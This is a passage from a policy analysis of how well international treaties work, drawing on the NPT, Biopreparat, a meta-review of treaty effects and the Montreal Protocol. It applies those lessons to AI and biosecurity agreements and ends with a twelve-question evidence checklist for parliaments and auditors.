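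The lack of checks also meant that the Soviet Union, which was breaking the treaty, could not confirm that the United States was keeping it. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but some of the Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that it continued in secret, and American officials had no inspection report that could have shown otherwise.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a useful comparison because it has inspectors. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Members have cheated, as Iraq did before 1991, but inspections make it much harder to complete a weapon. Nuclear material is far easier to count than germs, though, so the NPT's record doesn't prove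 that inspectors would have stopped Biopreparat.

### What studies of treaties have found

The broadest study of whether treaties work is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a review by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022). They searched 24,096 records, found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. The studies measured things as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted each result to a common statistical scale that shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance.

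Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. A few results were worse than no effect. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, links the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may have signed the convention for diplomatic credit, expecting no penalty for breaking it.

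Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice the review found that might help. Rules on complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is discouraging for most government work on extreme risks, since very little of it includes penalties. Larger negotiating groups also seemed to produce weaker effects.

Treaties' effects were largest when researchers measured from signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date the treaty came into force (Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*). Hoffman takes this as evidence that negotiating changes what governments consider normal, which would be encouraging for people who run talks. It could also mean that governments sign once they have already decided to change.

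That second possibility is part of a problem that affects nearly all research on treaties, because governments choose which ones to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains it with two kinds of country. The first never wanted a nuclear weapon and gave up nothing by joining the treaty. The second wanted one, joined under pressure, and was then held back by inspectors. Both appear in the data as members without a weapon, but the treaty changed only the second. Of 13 statistical studies of the NPT, six linked it to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link.

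The best study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. It estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a non-member 6.65%. If those rates held for twenty years, about 20% of members would try at some point, compared with 75% of non-members. CSIS considers this strong evidence but warns that researchers can't fully account for governments' interest in nuclear weapons, because governments hide it.

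Scholars also disagree about how much the problem matters. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can attract states that already intend to comply and still restrain them later. This is a good reason not to dismiss a treaty just because its members were already willing to comply.

Self-selection could distort the Hoffman review's results in either direction. For example, governments may accept penalties mainly where they expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. An average across a whole field can also hide a treaty that worked, and Poirier and Hoffman ask for better studies. The review covers treaties among three or more countries, so it doesn't directly test a dialogue between Washington and Beijing. Its results are best used to put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a security treaty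 without enforcement.

An official who can't get penalties into an agreement might at least ask for a body to run it. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 agreements since the First World War. Those between rival great powers were more likely to fail if the parties hadn't delegated any of the work to such a body, though with only 22 cases this finding is merely suggestive.

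### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol succeeded at all four levels. Governments met and signed it, companies stopped making most of the chemicals, and the ozone layer began to recover. Dreyfus, Montzka and colleagues (2023) expect the ozone layer to return to its pre-1980 condition by the middle of this century if states keep complying.

In March 1985, 25 countries and the European Community signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer. Less than two months later, researchers reported the hole over Antarctica, according to Eos, an earth science magazine. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and added limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members could then tighten the timetable for chemicals it already covered without negotiating a new treaty. They did so for one group of replacement chemicals soon after a 2007 study showed how much the protocol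 was also helping the climate (Scientific American's *How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb*). Richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones replace their equipment.

Scientists have also detected a large violation of the protocol. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Air samples pointed to eastern Asia, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could discover the problem without inspecting factories because the gas had drifted to measuring stations abroad.

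AI and biotechnology lack most of the conditions that made this possible:

| Condition | Ozone-damaging chemicals | Advanced AI | Dangerous biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can detect a violation** | Yes, in the air | Rarely, because most of the work happens inside data centres | Rarely, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory |
| **Few producers** | Yes | Yes for the strongest models, but anyone can copy an open one | No |
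| **Affordable substitutes** | Yes | None that does the same work | For some experiments |
| **Little advantage in cheating** | Yes, beyond some profit | No, because a lead could bring military and economic power | Usually, except for a weapons programme |
| **Small violations do little damage** | Yes | No | No |

The last condition is easy to overlook. The illegal CFC-11 came to thousands of tonnes a year, but it would only have delayed the ozone layer's recovery. A germ can reproduce, so one leak could start a pandemic. A level of treaty compliance that would be a great success for ozone, such as 98%, might therefore be a failure for engineered viruses. Officials who cite Montreal as a precedent for AI should also explain how they would detect violations without air samples.

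### Common failures and how to spot them

Talks usually lapse without an announcement. The sign of a lapse is a readout that gives no date for the next round, as happened after the 2024 Geneva meeting on AI. When a government says it will meet again "at an appropriate time", an auditor should record that no meeting is planned.

Some agreements are reported by only one side. An auditor can find them by comparing the governments' published accounts and crossing out every commitment that appears in just one. The auditor would cross out the unwritten Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

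Research programmes sometimes pay for work that their members would have funded anyway. The best evidence comes from applicants who narrowly missed a grant. Britain's Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, which leaves 41 to follow up. If 30 of those teams did the same work with other money, the grants probably changed little, but if only five did, the programme looks much more valuable. This comparison slightly overstates the programme's effect, because the winners had better proposals and would have found it easier to get money elsewhere. Lateness is a separate failing, so ITER's delays, for example, don't show that its members would have built the reactor without each other.

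A group may also exclude the countries where most of the risk originates. An auditor could list the last ten serious incidents or near misses and mark where each began. If seven began outside the member countries, the members are mostly checking places where fewer incidents begin. The Network has no Chinese member, so its exercises can't directly change how Chinese developers test their models, although its members can test those developers' open models.

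### A checklist for a parliament or auditor

Each question below is a request for evidence that someone can produce, because a confident official can answer almost any question without evidence. If the evidence is secret, a few legislators with security clearances could read it and report publicly whether it exists. If a programme does well on only the first five questions, it is active, but nobody knows whether it works.

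| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| 1. Which step towards the disaster should this work make harder? | A short description written before the first meeting |
| 2. What was the position at the start? | Dated figures or a survey of officials |
| 3. Did the sessions take place, and when is the next? | A calendar and a list of who attended, with their jobs |
| 4. Do all members describe the agreement in the same way? | Each government's own text |
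| 5. Which promises did members keep on time? | A full list, including the ones they missed |
| 6. What does any member now do differently? | A new law, order, budget line or test procedure |
| 7. Would it have done so anyway? | A comparison with non-members or rejected applicants |
| 8. Who checked, apart from the member itself? | A report by somebody with access and no stake in the result |
| 9. Could the checkers catch a cheat? | The result of an exercise in which somebody hid a violation on purpose |
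| 10. Do the members include the places where the danger arises? | A list of recent incidents by origin |
| 11. Is a staged attack harder than it used to be? | Repeated tests, with the number of attempts and successes |
| 12. What result would make the government stop or change course? | A written condition with a date |
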